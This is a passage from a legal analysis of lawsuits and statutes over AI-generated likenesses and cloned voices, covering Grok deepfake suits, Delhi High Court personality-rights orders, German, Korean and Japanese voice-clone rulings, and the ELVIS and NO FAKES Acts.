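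Courts have often enforced X's clause. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), a federal judge in California followed an earlier decision and sent a case to Texas, although the plaintiff had not opposed the move. Courts have been less willing to enforce Grok's own terms. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy suit, the judge found that the plaintiff "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the Texas clause, PPC Land reported. On 22 October another California judge reached a similar conclusion about Grok's sign-up page and refused to send a subscription dispute to private arbitration, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). Neither case concerned a likeness. xAI can make the notice larger for new customers, but that won't bind people who signed up under the old one.

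St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that X's terms don't apply to her suit because it concerns images of her that she never agreed to, not her own use of the platform. This makes sense, since Grok can alter a photograph of someone who has never had an account. But a clause covering all disputes related to "the Service" is broad enough to give xAI an argument against any account holder.

The terms are much less useful against Roe. If she never opened an account with X or Grok, she never agreed to them. The same would be true of any Tennessee plaintiff without an account. A teenager who did have one could argue that she was too young to be bound by the contract. People without accounts may also be the least able to find out that somebody used Grok on them.

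### The ruling on pseudonyms

In May xAI asked the court to make the Doe plaintiffs use their real names. Federal lawsuits are normally public, and a defendant may find it harder to investigate an accuser whose name it can't mention to witnesses. Judges in California weigh that against how serious the threatened harm is and whether the plaintiff's fear of it is reasonable.

Pitts ruled for the plaintiffs on 30 July. He found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The decision doesn't address xAI's liability, but it may determine who is willing to sue. A little over a hundred people saw the picture of Doe before X removed it, and a lawsuit under her real name could lead far more people to search for it. Offlimits avoided this problem by suing on behalf of people it never had to name, but an American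 charity generally can't sue for damages on other people's behalf.

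## Akira Nandan's case: Indian orders against film makers, uploaders and platforms

Akira Nandan, a 21-year-old student, says Sambhawaami Studios used AI to cast him as the romantic lead of an hour-long film without his permission. The studio posted it on YouTube and advertised it as the world's first global AI movie. Nandan sued the studio, the unknown people behind other AI videos of him, and the platforms. Unlike the American plaintiffs in the Grok cases, he did not sue a company for making the AI. On 23 January 2026 the Delhi High Court granted him an ex parte interim injunction. There is no report of a ruling on whether the studio or anyone else is liable.

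### What each defendant had to do

Nandan's father, Pawan Kalyan, is a film star and the deputy chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. Nandan had played a cameo in one film and says he contributed to the music of another. In *Akira Desai alias Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* (2026), Justice Tushar Rao Gedela of the Delhi High Court found that Nandan had a strong prima facie case. He inferred Nandan's fame partly from the film in dispute, calling its use of AI to give him the lead role "a testament to his distinctive image and persona". This reasoning is circular, because anyone a stranger chose to fake would count as famous, though it would help victims who aren't.

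Gedela barred the studio from publishing the film or exploiting Nandan's name, image, voice or likeness in any other way, and told it to immediately take down the links listed in an annex. The same bans applied to the unknown defendants. Meta had to tell the users behind the listed Facebook and Instagram links to remove them within 72 hours, and had to remove the links itself if the users did not. Meta also had three weeks to give Nandan the account owners' subscriber and login details.

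The first version of the order mistakenly addressed the bans to all "defendants", so it forbade Google and X to imitate Nandan, and it applied the 72-hour procedure only to Meta. At the parties' request, the Delhi High Court corrected this on 5 February. The bans now bind only the studio and the unknown defendants, and Google and X have the same removal and disclosure duties as Meta. Gedela described the platforms as "only the implementing parties" and did not summon them to answer the suit. The platforms don't need the safe harbour at this stage, because nobody is asking the court to hold them liable.

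The studio's lawyer said it had complied. Both sides thought they might settle, so Gedela sent them to mediation. He had also asked the lawyers to help him write a standard procedure for such orders, and they were still discussing a draft in February. There is no report of a settlement or finished guidelines.

### How to sue someone without knowing their name

Indian courts call an unidentified defendant "John Doe" or "Ashok Kumar". The made-up name lets a plaintiff sue before he knows who posted a video, and the process usually has four steps:

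1. The plaintiff gives the court a list of links. Nandan's has 47 entries, one of which contains 21 links.
2. The judge bars the unknown people from misusing the plaintiff's persona and orders the platforms to remove what they posted.
3. The platforms disclose "basic subscriber information", such as a name, phone number, email address and IP address.
4. The plaintiff adds the real people to the suit, and the court summons them to answer it. In one such suit, the Delhi High Court (2025) told the plaintiff to amend the list of parties once he had this information.

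An uploader may therefore learn about the case only when the video disappears. The disclosed details may be useless if a scammer opened the account with a false name and a disposable phone number.

Three other Delhi High Court orders show how much of this is standard. Ankur Warikoo, a personal finance influencer, sued over deepfakes that showed him inviting followers to WhatsApp groups for stock tips. In *Ankur Warikoo & Anr. v. John Doe & Ors* (2025), Justice Amit Bansal made an order against the unknown makers and Meta. Aniruddha Joshi, a spiritual leader, complained of fake sermons and other AI pictures of him, and Gedela ruled on his application in *Dr Aniruddha Dhairyadhar Joshi v. John Does Ashok Kumars & Ors* (2026). Gedela also granted an order to Aman Gupta, a judge on the television programme *Shark Tank India*. Gupta had complained of chatbots that impersonated him, fake event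 bookings, merchandise and pornographic deepfakes, according to LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Protects Entrepreneur Aman Gupta's Personality Rights* (2026).

All four orders restrain unknown people and require platforms to remove listed material and disclose who posted it. The deadlines and the procedures for new copies vary.

| Order | Deadline for removal | Disclosure | New copies |
|---|---|---|---|
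| Warikoo, May 2025 | 36 hours | To the court, on affidavit | Meta has 36 hours from his request; if it has doubts, he can return to court |
| Nandan, January 2026, as corrected | 72 hours, uploader first | To Nandan, within three weeks | No procedure for reporting them to platforms |
| Joshi, February 2026 | 48 hours from his complaint | To Joshi, within three weeks | "Similar" content, if someone uploaded it from India |
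| Gupta, May 2026 | Not reported | Phone numbers, email addresses and user information | Suspension of new infringing domain names, once he sends supporting material |

New copies are the hardest problem for these orders. Nandan could never keep up with people who upload copies in seconds if he had to return to court for each one, but he would effectively decide what is unlawful if platforms had to remove whatever he reported. Warikoo's order handles this problem best, because Meta can question a request and a judge then decides. Joshi's order has no such step, although its word "similar" is vague and could cover a news report that shows a clip of a fake sermon.

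In August, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani of the Delhi High Court explained a narrower procedure in *Alakh Pandey v. John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026), a suit by an online physics teacher. If a blocked website reappears at a new address, Pandey can send an affidavit to the internet provider or domain registrar, which checks only whether the new site is technically a copy of the old one. Pandey must also apply to add the site to the suit, and he risks a sanction if his affidavit is false. Bhambhani reasoned that an intermediary has to stay neutral to keep its safe harbour, so a court can't give it discretion to block sites at a plaintiff's request.

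This works well for a copied website because the company can compare it with the original. It is harder with a new deepfake of Nandan, because someone has to decide whether it shows him and whether it is a joke.

### Why nobody sued the maker of the model

Nandan's complaints included the use of "AI models trained on" his photographs. But the order does not identify the model used to make the film, and no company was a party as the model's developer. Google was a party as the owner of YouTube, and the order does not indicate whether the studio used one of Google's models.

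The studio, as the user, was much easier to sue because it had chosen Nandan, made the film and put its own name on it. Nandan could ask the court to stop the studio without relying on Justice Chagla's broad theory in Arijit Singh's case that supplying a cloning tool is itself a wrong. The AI companies in the orders for Nautiyal and Sonakshi Sinha were more exposed to liability because their services allegedly offered voices or chatbots under the celebrities' names.

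A toolmaker also couldn't have removed the film from YouTube, which was what Nandan needed most urgently. And he may not have known which toolmaker to sue, because an hour-long film could combine one company's images with another's voices, and viewers can't tell which tools produced them.

The studio knows which software made the videos, and Gedela could have asked when he told it to submit copies on a pen drive, but he did not. The disclosure orders also require platforms to identify account owners, but not to say how the owners made the videos. As long as judges ask only for that, the developer will usually stay out of the case, and another studio can use the same tool to put an actor in a film without consent.

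### The February 2026 rules on synthetic media

The Indian government has since given some toolmakers duties. On 10 February 2026 the electronics ministry amended the IT Rules of 2021, with effect from 20 February, according to the law firm JSA's note *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026). The IT Rules set out the due diligence an intermediary must observe to keep the safe harbour in Section 79 of the Information Technology Act.

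The amendments cover "synthetically generated information". Under the definition quoted by Freshfields, this means sound or images that a computer has created or altered so that they appear real, and that depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The definition does not include AI-generated text, so it would cover a chatbot that speaks in a convincing copy of Gupta's voice but not one that only types in his style.

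An intermediary that offers a tool for creating or spreading synthetic media must label that media prominently, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). Outlook Money's *India's IT Amendment Rules 2026* adds that files must carry permanent metadata and a unique identifier so that people can trace their origin. If the identifier survives copying and editing, it could help a plaintiff like Nandan find out which tool to name in his suit.

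Large social networks must ask uploaders to declare synthetic content, check those declarations and make sure the content carries a label. The amendments also expand intermediaries' duties to detect unlawful synthetic content themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. SCC Online (2026) reported that intermediaries must explain the rules to their users at least once every three months.

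An intermediary now has three hours, down from 36, to remove content after a court order or government notice. It has two hours, down from 24, when someone complains of a nude or sexual image of themselves or of an impersonation, including a morphed picture. The two-hour rule matters more to people who can't afford to sue, because they don't need a court order to use it. The explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* points out that the shorter deadlines apply to all content, not only AI content.

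A company that fails in these duties can lose its safe harbour. It can then no longer end the claim by pointing out that somebody else posted the video, but to hold the company liable, the plaintiff must still prove that it violated his rights.

The threat of losing safe harbour is serious for YouTube but may matter little for a video generator, which may not have that protection because it composes the whole video. If the studio downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, there may have been no intermediary at that stage to label anything.

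Labels would also have done little for Nandan. Viewers could already tell from the film's title that it was made with AI, and he objected because he had not agreed to be in it. A label might have helped Warikoo's followers, who thought he was really offering stock tips, but the swindlers had a strong reason not to use one.

Judges do not seem to have adjusted to the new deadlines. Gedela gave the platforms 48 hours in Joshi's case, four days after the three-hour rule took effect. In August another judge allowed 36 hours in Khushi Kapoor's case. A platform that took a day would comply with either order, but the plaintiff could still argue that it had failed in its due diligence.

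### What the lists of links sweep in

Nandan's annex begins with the film and ends with a fake account on X. It includes a page that allegedly collected donations in his name, which sounds like fraud. But it also includes a cartoon-style clip with 34 likes, a video of Nandan walking beside a cheetah, an account with 12 followers, and a post about Nandan's clothes with a photograph of him and the price of an outfit. The owner of one account used the description "editor, not impersonating". Gedela did not discuss any of these separately.

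In *D.M. Entertainment v. Baby Gift House* (2010), a case about dolls based on the singer Daler Mehndi, the Delhi High Court warned that too much emphasis on publicity rights can chill free speech, and that caricature and parody might not infringe them. Justice Gedela quoted the passage and should have applied it to the links, but he did not.

He also relied on facts the studio might have corrected. He wrote that the film's views were "growing by the minute", although the annex recorded that both versions and the trailer had been private since at least the day before. Eight short clips from the film were still public, so the order had a purpose, but acting against the main film was less urgent than he thought.

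Joshi's list includes AI pictures of him riding an eagle and cutting a cake with gods, and a dozen illustrations of his own editorials. Joshi said that some devotees portrayed him as a god, contrary to his teachings. Meta's lawyer replied that none of the material was unlawful and that devotees were only expressing their faith. Gedela put off that question until the final hearing of the application but ordered the removals anyway. Gedela should not have ordered the devotees' pictures removed before deciding whether they were unlawful, because that was the whole dispute.

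Aakanksha Kumar, an independent researcher, thinks the problem starts with what plaintiffs ask for. Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, describes a template that hardly changes with the facts and treats any unauthorised use of a persona as a violation. She argues that "personality rights" bundle at least six different claims. For instance, selling a picture of Gupta raises the question of who may profit from his fame. Using his picture to sell headphones also raises the question of whether buyers think he endorsed them, which needs different evidence. In April, Kumar (2026), in *Part II*, had criticised the court for putting fan activity, merchandise and AI misuse in one category. Kaur (2025), in *Delhi HC’s Orders in Sadhguru & Ankur Warikoo Cases*, made a similar complaint about orders without a firm basis in doctrine.

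The criticism is less convincing for Warikoo's order than for Nandan's or Joshi's. Warikoo had reported the deepfakes to Meta, the cybercrime police and a government appeals committee. One video stayed up for more than five months and reached almost 66,000 views, and he said Meta had removed one copy of a deepfake while leaving an identical one online. Meanwhile, people were losing money. A court can't notify swindlers whose names it doesn't know, and waiting until it finds them would let the losses continue. Meta had received advance notice of the hearing but did not appear.

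Those are good reasons to act quickly against a financial scam, and they may also justify removing a fake sermon that followers believe, but they don't justify treating a cartoon the same way. The new deadlines will probably lead to more mistakes, because a platform with two hours to judge a complaint risks losing its safe harbour if it wrongly keeps a video, but usually risks very little if it wrongly removes a joke.

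### Orders that judges narrowed

Delhi judges have sometimes separated jokes and criticism from abuse. In the film-maker Karan Johar's case, Justice Arora left eight links alone after hearing arguments about parody, Supreme Today reported. In an order for the podcaster Raj Shamani, the court noted that true parody, satire or criticism might need separate litigation, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Creators Join the Rights Battle* (2025).

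The Delhi High Court gave a clearer refusal in a political case, *Raghav Chadha v. Ashok Kumar John Doe and Ors* (2026). Chadha, a politician, sued over AI videos and pictures that mocked his political decisions. Some of the material allegedly suggested that he had sold himself for money. On 1 July 2026, the judge declined to ban such satire in general and ordered the removal only of explicit, vulgar items. LiveLaw reported five such items, while RawLaw's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown of Six Vulgar AI Posts* reported six.

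In Pandey's case, Bhambhani wrote on 5 August that personality rights as Pandey claimed them "may be over broad" and open to misuse. He did not want them used to suppress information about wrongdoing or wipe out parody. He limited protection to sexually vulgar portrayals, unlicensed commercial use and impersonation, citing the 2010 decision that Gedela also cited.

He was less careful in his order than in his reasoning. He granted the injunction in the terms Pandey had requested, which cover use of his name or image "in any manner whatsoever", and left out the three limits he had stated two paragraphs earlier. He also relied on a table that Pandey's lawyer had sorted into categories. Judging by their titles, some of the 43 items under "vulgar" may be ordinary memes, such as a GIF for Women's Day, though a title doesn't show what is in the picture.

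Six days later the actress Janhvi Kapoor asked Bhambhani to order the removal of 6,884 links. *Delhi High Court Refuses Blanket Takedown Order In Janhvi Kapoor's Personality Rights* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that he ordered the removal of 552, about 8 percent, that appeared grossly vulgar or pornographic. He postponed a decision on links that allegedly made money from her persona or used it to promote goods. On 13 August he granted no new relief to Aaradhya Bachchan, the daughter of Aishwarya and Abhishek, in her 2023 suit, and asked whether fake news or reputational damage violates any intellectual property right.

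Khushi Kapoor, Janhvi's younger sister, had the same lawyer but a different judge, Justice Jyoti Singh. Kumar notes that nobody appeared for Khushi on 11 August when the court called her case a second time. The next morning, after Bhambhani had refused Janhvi's long list, the lawyer asked for the removal of only about 170 links. Singh granted that request and the general ban that also bound SeaArt and JanitorAI.

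## The Berlin dubbing actor: a user pays for a cloned voice

Like Akira Nandan, the German voice actor Manfred Lehmann sued the person who published an AI imitation of him, not the company that supplied it. Lehmann's case got much further. On 20 August 2025, after hearing a witness, a Berlin court ordered a YouTube creator to pay him €4,000 for two videos narrated in a clone of his voice. This was a first-instance judgment on the merits (case number 2 O 202/24). CMS's *Lehmann v. YouTube* (2024), a tracker page the law firm has since updated, still listed it as the latest step in May 2026, but attributed it to a Munich court.

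### A heroic narrator for two political videos

Lehmann is the usual German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. The published judgment, LG Berlin II (2025), omits the names, but IPKat (2025), an intellectual property blog, identifies him. The creator had 190,000 subscribers and an online shop whose products included "woke zero" T-shirts. His two videos mocked the German government of the time. In the comments, viewers recognised the narrator as Willis's German voice, and some named Lehmann.

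In September 2023 Lehmann's lawyer demanded that the creator stop and pay the legal costs. The creator promised to stop but refused to pay either those costs or the €2,000 per video that Lehmann then requested. So the court only had to decide the claims for money. Härting's *Voice clones by AI in court* reports that the court also ordered the creator to cease and desist, but the judgment contains no such order.

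The creator said he had wanted an authentic, heroic-sounding voice and had used the one his AI software suggested. He thought he was entitled to use it because he had bought it. He also argued that listeners would think of Willis rather than Lehmann, and that Lehmann had sounded different when he spoke at the hearing.

The court was not persuaded by the last two points. Everyone knows that Willis isn't German and that other people dub his films. At the hearing, Lehmann spoke in his everyday voice rather than the one he uses for Willis, and the court still noticed a clear resemblance.

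### What the creator had taken

Germany has a statute on portraits but none on voices, so the court relied on the general right of personality. A Hamburg court had already applied that right in 1989 to an impersonator who copied a dead comedian's voice for advertising. The Berlin court saw no reason to treat software differently from an impersonator. Judge Breyer read *Midler* the same way in David Greene's case.

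It was enough that a considerable part of the audience would think the man who dubs Willis had narrated the videos, even if they didn't know who he was. This helps dubbing actors, because many people may recognize their voices without knowing their names.

Lehmann's claim was for unjust enrichment under sections 812 and 818 of the German Civil Code. It has three steps:

1. The defendant has used something whose commercial value belongs to the claimant. The court held that a well-known voice has such value and that only its owner may decide who uses it for business.
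2. The defendant had no legal ground for the use, such as consent.
3. Since nobody can hand back the use of a voice, the defendant pays what it was worth.

None of these steps depends on what the defendant knew. PPC Land's *German court rules AI voice cloning violates personality rights* calls the €4,000 "damages", but damages in German law require fault, and this payment did not. The court did find fault on a separate claim for €1,155.80 in lawyers' fees, because the defendant "could have recognized" that his use was unlawful, though it didn't explain how. A user with no way of knowing would still have owed the €4,000, but perhaps not the fees.

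### Why satire was no excuse

The German constitution protects both opinion and art, and the court accepted that the videos might be satirical. But the videos made fun of ministers, and the joke had nothing to do with Lehmann or Willis. In the court's view, their role was to attract viewers, and the creator directed those viewers to his shop at the end of each video. The court contrasted this with advertisements that make fun of the celebrity whose picture they use. It also said the creator could go on attacking the government without Lehmann's voice.

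The court also held it against the creator that viewers might think Lehmann shared his politics and endorsed his merchandise, which could hurt Lehmann with people who disliked both. He had not labelled the voice as AI-generated, which also counted against him. The court reached the same result under the GDPR, finding no consent, no overriding interest, and no exemption for art or journalism.

The point about the shop is convincing. The argument that he could have used another voice is weaker, because a satirist can nearly always make his point another way, and an action hero complaining about cabinet ministers is arguably funnier than an anonymous narrator. Without the shop, the case would have been much closer. The court left open whether artistic freedom can ever justify a voice clone that makes people think the person really said the words.

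### Pricing a licence that Lehmann never granted

The court valued the use at a notional licence fee, the amount reasonable parties would have agreed on, regardless of whether Lehmann would have accepted the job. In a 2021 case about pictures, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned that someone who uses another person's image commercially shows that he thinks it has value, and must pay accordingly. The Berlin court applied the same reasoning to voices.

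A man who had been finding Lehmann work for years testified that Lehmann was the most-booked advertising voice in Germany and that his minimum fee for an advertisement with pictures started at about €1,800, for limited use. The court thought the price was higher here because the channel was fairly large and nobody had agreed on an end date. It settled on at least €2,000 per video, the amount Lehmann had requested. A German court can't award more than the claimant requests, so the market price may have been higher.

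This method works well for someone with an established fee. A person who has never been paid to speak would find it very hard to prove what a licence was worth, even if the clone harmed her more.

It is also a weak deterrent. If Lehmann catches one in ten of the people who clone his voice, they will pay an average of €200 per video in licence fees, compared with €2,000 if they had asked first. Legal costs narrow the gap, and this creator also had to pay the costs of the lawsuit. But the award includes no punitive damages like those Tom Waits won.

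### One sentence about the supplier

The court said in a single sentence that it was irrelevant whether the creator had paid the AI company for a right to use the voice, because nobody had alleged that Lehmann had given the company his consent. Without that consent, the company could not grant the creator the right.

The sentence also indicates that consent might have protected the creator, but it would have had to cover both making the AI voice and passing it on to others for advertising. The creator had to raise this defence, although the supplier, if anyone, would have had the paperwork. A month before the Berlin court ordered a customer to pay, Judge Oetken had written that Lovo's customers could be liable alongside Lovo under New York law, but no customer was a defendant in that case.

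The judgment does not identify the software supplier or explain how it made the voice. Lehmann had not sued the supplier, so LG Berlin II had no reason to decide whether the supplier owed him anything. The court called the resemblance deliberate but did not make clear whether the creator or the supplier had intended it. The supplier may have cloned Lehmann's voice before the creator opened the program, if the software really suggested the voice, or the creator may have chosen it himself by uploading a clip from a Willis film.

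The enrichment claim could probably apply to a company that offered the clone as one of its voices, because that company too would be making money from Lehmann's voice. Its notional fee would also be far higher, because Lehmann charges about €2,000 for one advertisement and the company would need a licence to let any customer make any number of them. The claim is much harder to make against a company whose tool only copies whatever a customer uploads. The Amsterdam order against xAI doesn't settle the matter either, because the judge told the developer to stop without deciding whether it was liable.

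### Could the creator get his money back?

A user who bought a voice in good faith would have to sue the supplier under their contract. Under German sales law, a product is defective if a third party can assert rights over it against the buyer. The buyer can then claim damages unless the seller shows that it was not at fault. He loses the claim if he knew about the defect when he bought the product, and usually also if he missed it through gross negligence. A subscription may count as a rental or a digital service instead of a sale, which would change the details. The supplier may also use its terms to choose another country's law or cap its liability.

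Much would depend on what the creator saw on his screen. He has a decent case if the menu read "Hero 3" and the company promised full commercial rights, but a poor one if it read "German Bruce Willis", because he could hardly claim not to know whose voice it was. If he uploaded the sample himself, the company may even have a claim against him, since a voice-cloning service has good reason to make customers promise that they hold the rights.

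He would also have to show what he had lost. The supplier could argue that the €4,000 wasn't a loss, since he had used a voice worth €4,000 and was only paying for it. He would answer that he could have picked a generic voice at no extra cost and never wanted one worth €2,000 per video. That answer sounds convincing from a buyer who didn't recognise the voice, but not from one who chose it because viewers would recognise it. The fee for Lehmann's first letter is a clearer loss. The cost of the lawsuit is less clear, because he could have avoided it by paying in 2023.

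Even a customer with a good claim against the supplier can recover only what the supplier is able to pay. Lovo promised its subscribers full commercial rights and then went bankrupt. A customer who has not seen the actor's written consent is relying on the supplier to be honest and able to pay.

### A singer who stopped the supplier in Seoul

A South Korean singer avoided having to pursue users one by one by pursuing the company that sold the singer's voice. *목소리에도 주인이 있다* ("A voice has an owner too"), a column by a Korean lawyer, describes the case (Jeong, 2026). The singer, who performs theme songs for cartoons and advertisements, had supplied recordings for AI training. The company used them to make voice data for speech and song synthesis and sold that data as a product.

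On 21 July 2025 the Seoul Central District Court issued an injunction against the sales (case 2025카합20687), and the order became final. The court applied the Korean unfair competition act, which since June 2022 has prohibited businesses from exploiting a widely known person's name, portrait, voice or signature in ways contrary to fair commercial practice. Nobody disputed that the singer had handed over the recordings, but the contract mentioned only training data. It did not state that the result might sound almost identical to the singer or that the company might sell it, so the court held that the singer had not agreed to the sale.

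Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage make almost the same argument against Lovo. The Korean order also protects future customers by barring the company from selling the voice. But because the order was an injunction, the court did not decide what the company owed for the copies already sold or whether buyers could ask for a refund.

### The Tokyo ruling on videos that were already gone

In November 2025, the Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued TikTok's operator in the Tokyo District Court, seeking the deletion of videos whose narrator sounded like him. Tsuda is known for his deep voice and for playing Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous TikTok account called "Nanami" had posted at least 188 of these videos, about urban legends and similar subjects, between July 2024 and September 2025. The account had about 210,000 followers, according to *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against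 AI-Generated Voice Use*, a report on Nippon.com.

TikTok replied that this was a "generic male voice". According to Amber V (2026), *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*, it said the uploader had explained on another website that he had trained the AI on a friend's voice. This defence resembles Google's claim that the voice of NotebookLM's male host comes from a hired actor, but it is less believable because the account bore the name of Tsuda's own character.

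By May 2026 the account was gone, and TikTok said it no longer had the videos on its servers. On 30 September the court dismissed Tsuda's claim because there was nothing left to delete. But *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi wrote that a voice is "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". Using Tsuda's voice without permission, with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal, could therefore infringe his publicity rights. KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却* (2026) adds the condition that the voice must be able to attract customers.

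It was the first time a Japanese court had recognised such a right in a voice, and voice actors have good reason to welcome it. But Takahashi could have dismissed the case without deciding that point, so another court could more easily depart from it. There is no report of an appeal.

Lehmann's opponent had also stopped before the court ruled. Lehmann's claim survived because he wanted payment for what had already happened, while Tsuda had asked only for deletion. The account in Tsuda's case reportedly earned between ¥500,000 and ¥750,000 a month. If it did so for all 15 months, it took in between ¥7.5 million and ¥11.25 million, and the ruling did not take any of that away. Lehmann knew whom to sue, but to claim the money, Tsuda would have had to identify an anonymous uploader, which is much harder when the uploader deletes everything once a lawsuit arrives.

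In August 2026, an advisory body to Japan's justice ministry said that generative AI developers and providers may share liability for imitating a voice, depending on the degree of the infringement, according to the Korean news report *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다* (Park, 2026). That guidance would not have helped Tsuda against TikTok, which he had sued only for hosting the videos.

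## Statutes that name the maker of the tool

The German and Japanese courts that heard Lehmann's and Tsuda's cases had no statute that named the company behind a voice clone. Tennessee has had one since July 2024. A bill in the US Senate and a new EU ban also address the makers of tools, though each has a different scope.

### The main purpose test in Tennessee

Tennessee's ELVIS Act added the voice to the state's right of publicity and created two new claims. One is against anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it. The other is against toolmakers. Under the enacted text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *HB2091*, it has three elements:

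1. The defendant makes available "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device".
2. The tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of a particular, identifiable individual.
3. The defendant knows that the individual did not authorise making that photograph, voice or likeness available.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) summarises the second element as a purpose of making *unauthorised* recordings. The statute's text is broader, because authorisation appears only in the third element. A company that clones only consenting customers may therefore have the purpose the statute describes, but it is protected because it doesn't know of any missing consent.

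Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* calls the claim against toolmakers a novel form of secondary liability. A singer suing in Tennessee may not have to meet the ordinary test for aiding and abetting, because supplying the tool can be enough for liability. The Tennessee rule is close to what Justice Chagla wrote in Arijit Singh's case, but it limits which tools count.

Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* points out that the act does not define "primary purpose or function". A violation can also be a misdemeanour. The law firm Orrick still listed the toolmaker provision in its 2026 tracker of AI laws, but no court is reported to have applied it.

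### Three products under the test

A cloning site with a menu of 500 celebrities is the easiest case, but even here the wording is open to dispute. The owner could argue that the site's purpose is to produce many people's voices, not those of "a particular" individual. A court could answer that each menu item is a separate piece of software that produces one person's voice. The court's reading is better, because under the owner's reading a site could escape the law by adding another singer. Knowledge is easy to prove, since the owner knows which celebrities signed a contract.

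A general speech model that reads text aloud in the voices of paid actors should be safe. A tool that copies the voice in any clip a customer uploads is a less clear case. Its purpose may be general, but every voice it produces belongs to a particular person, so it meets the second element on a literal reading of "function". The developer would then have to argue that it did not know which voices its customers lacked permission to use. A letter from a singer objecting to the use of her voice would weaken that defence for her voice, but not for anyone else's.

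Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* advises developers to prohibit unauthorised likenesses in their terms and to be careful how they market their tools. The marketing precaution matters more, because offering a famous singer's voice in an advertisement is good evidence of what the tool is for.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On the day of release, the developer of a general open-weight model is in much the same position as the developer of a general hosted model. Their positions differ once a singer complains, because the open-weight developer can take down its own download page but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The act requires the defendant to have knowledge when it makes the tool available, so a later complaint probably doesn't make the original release unlawful.

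Whoever trains a copy of the model on one singer's recordings and uploads the result is the one at real risk, because the file's only function is to imitate that singer's voice. A site that hosts the file also "makes available" a tool, and it would have the necessary knowledge once the singer wrote to it. Section 230 might still protect the site in some parts of the country.

### The NO FAKES Act and its new federal right

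Senators Marsha Blackburn and Chris Coons want a similar federal rule. They introduced the current NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026, the fourth version in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). No report shows that either chamber has passed it since.

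The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The bill defines a replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. This definition excludes human imitators like Ula Hedwig, whereas Latham & Watkins read the Tennessee act as covering them. The bill also excludes Eduardo Calle's saxophone, because it covers only voices and visual likenesses.

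A living person could not sell the right but could license it for up to ten years, in a signed document with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. Under this rule, Lovo could not have relied on Paul Lehrman's Fiverr messages, which mentioned only academic research, to sell a clone of his voice. The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs who kept using it could renew it for up to 70.

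### Three ways for a product to fail

Under the bill, a company would be liable for offering a product or service if any one of these is true:

1. It is primarily designed to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
2. It has only limited commercially significant use apart from that.
3. The company promotes it for that purpose, or someone acting in concert with the company does so with its knowledge.

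The wording closely follows the 1998 copyright rule against tools for breaking digital locks and resembles the Supreme Court's test in *Cox*. In all cases, the company must know that it is offering a forbidden kind of product, or wilfully avoid knowing.

The cloning site would fail at least the first and third tests, and the bill denies such a site the platform safe harbour. The minimum award against a company is $25,000 "per product or service", or the actual damages plus profits if they are greater. The bill doesn't make clear whether each of the 500 voices is a product, which would bring the minimum to $12.5 million, or the whole site is one service, which would make it as low as $25,000.

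The third test matters most for Suno. The company could be responsible for its marketing partners' alleged tutorials on imitating named acts if the partners acted in concert with it and it knew about the tutorials. Suno could reply that a song in Isbell's style isn't readily identifiable as his voice, and it would probably be right about most of the demonstrations in the complaint.

Under the bill, a developer whose product passes all three tests would not be directly or secondarily liable for replicas merely because it supplied the tool that made them. This would protect developers of general speech models and general open-weight models. It would also protect xAI, which did not design Grok to undress specifically identified people, since Grok would undress almost anyone. A test built around named targets works badly against a tool that can imitate anyone. The protection might not cover pictures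 that appeared under the @grok account, because publishing a picture is a separate act from supplying a tool.

The bill would partly settle the question that David Greene's case leaves open. A "purely coincidental" resemblance is a defence only if the person has no public recognition or the voice has no commercial value. Greene is a well-known broadcaster, so Google probably could not use that defence even if it never had him in mind. He would still have to prove that Google knew, or avoided knowing, that its host was an unauthorised replica. Google could also invoke the bill's protection for tools over podcasts that users generate, though less easily over its own demonstrations. A serious gap is that the bill does not expressly protect a hired actor who naturally sounds like somebody famous.

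The bill would not decide the current lawsuits, because it covers only conduct after its enactment. It would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, with exceptions that include claims already available on 2 January 2025. The ELVIS Act, New York's sections 50 and 51 and the *Midler* rule would therefore still apply.

### The conditions for platforms

A platform would keep its protection if it removed a replica as soon as feasible after a proper notice. Sites built around user uploads, such as YouTube, would also have to remove later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of the reported file. This would cover the exact copies that Akira Nandan's order left him to pursue himself. The bill's main example of a fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a cropped copy could go undetected unless the platform chose a method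 that tolerates edits. Platforms would not have to search for replicas that nobody had reported.

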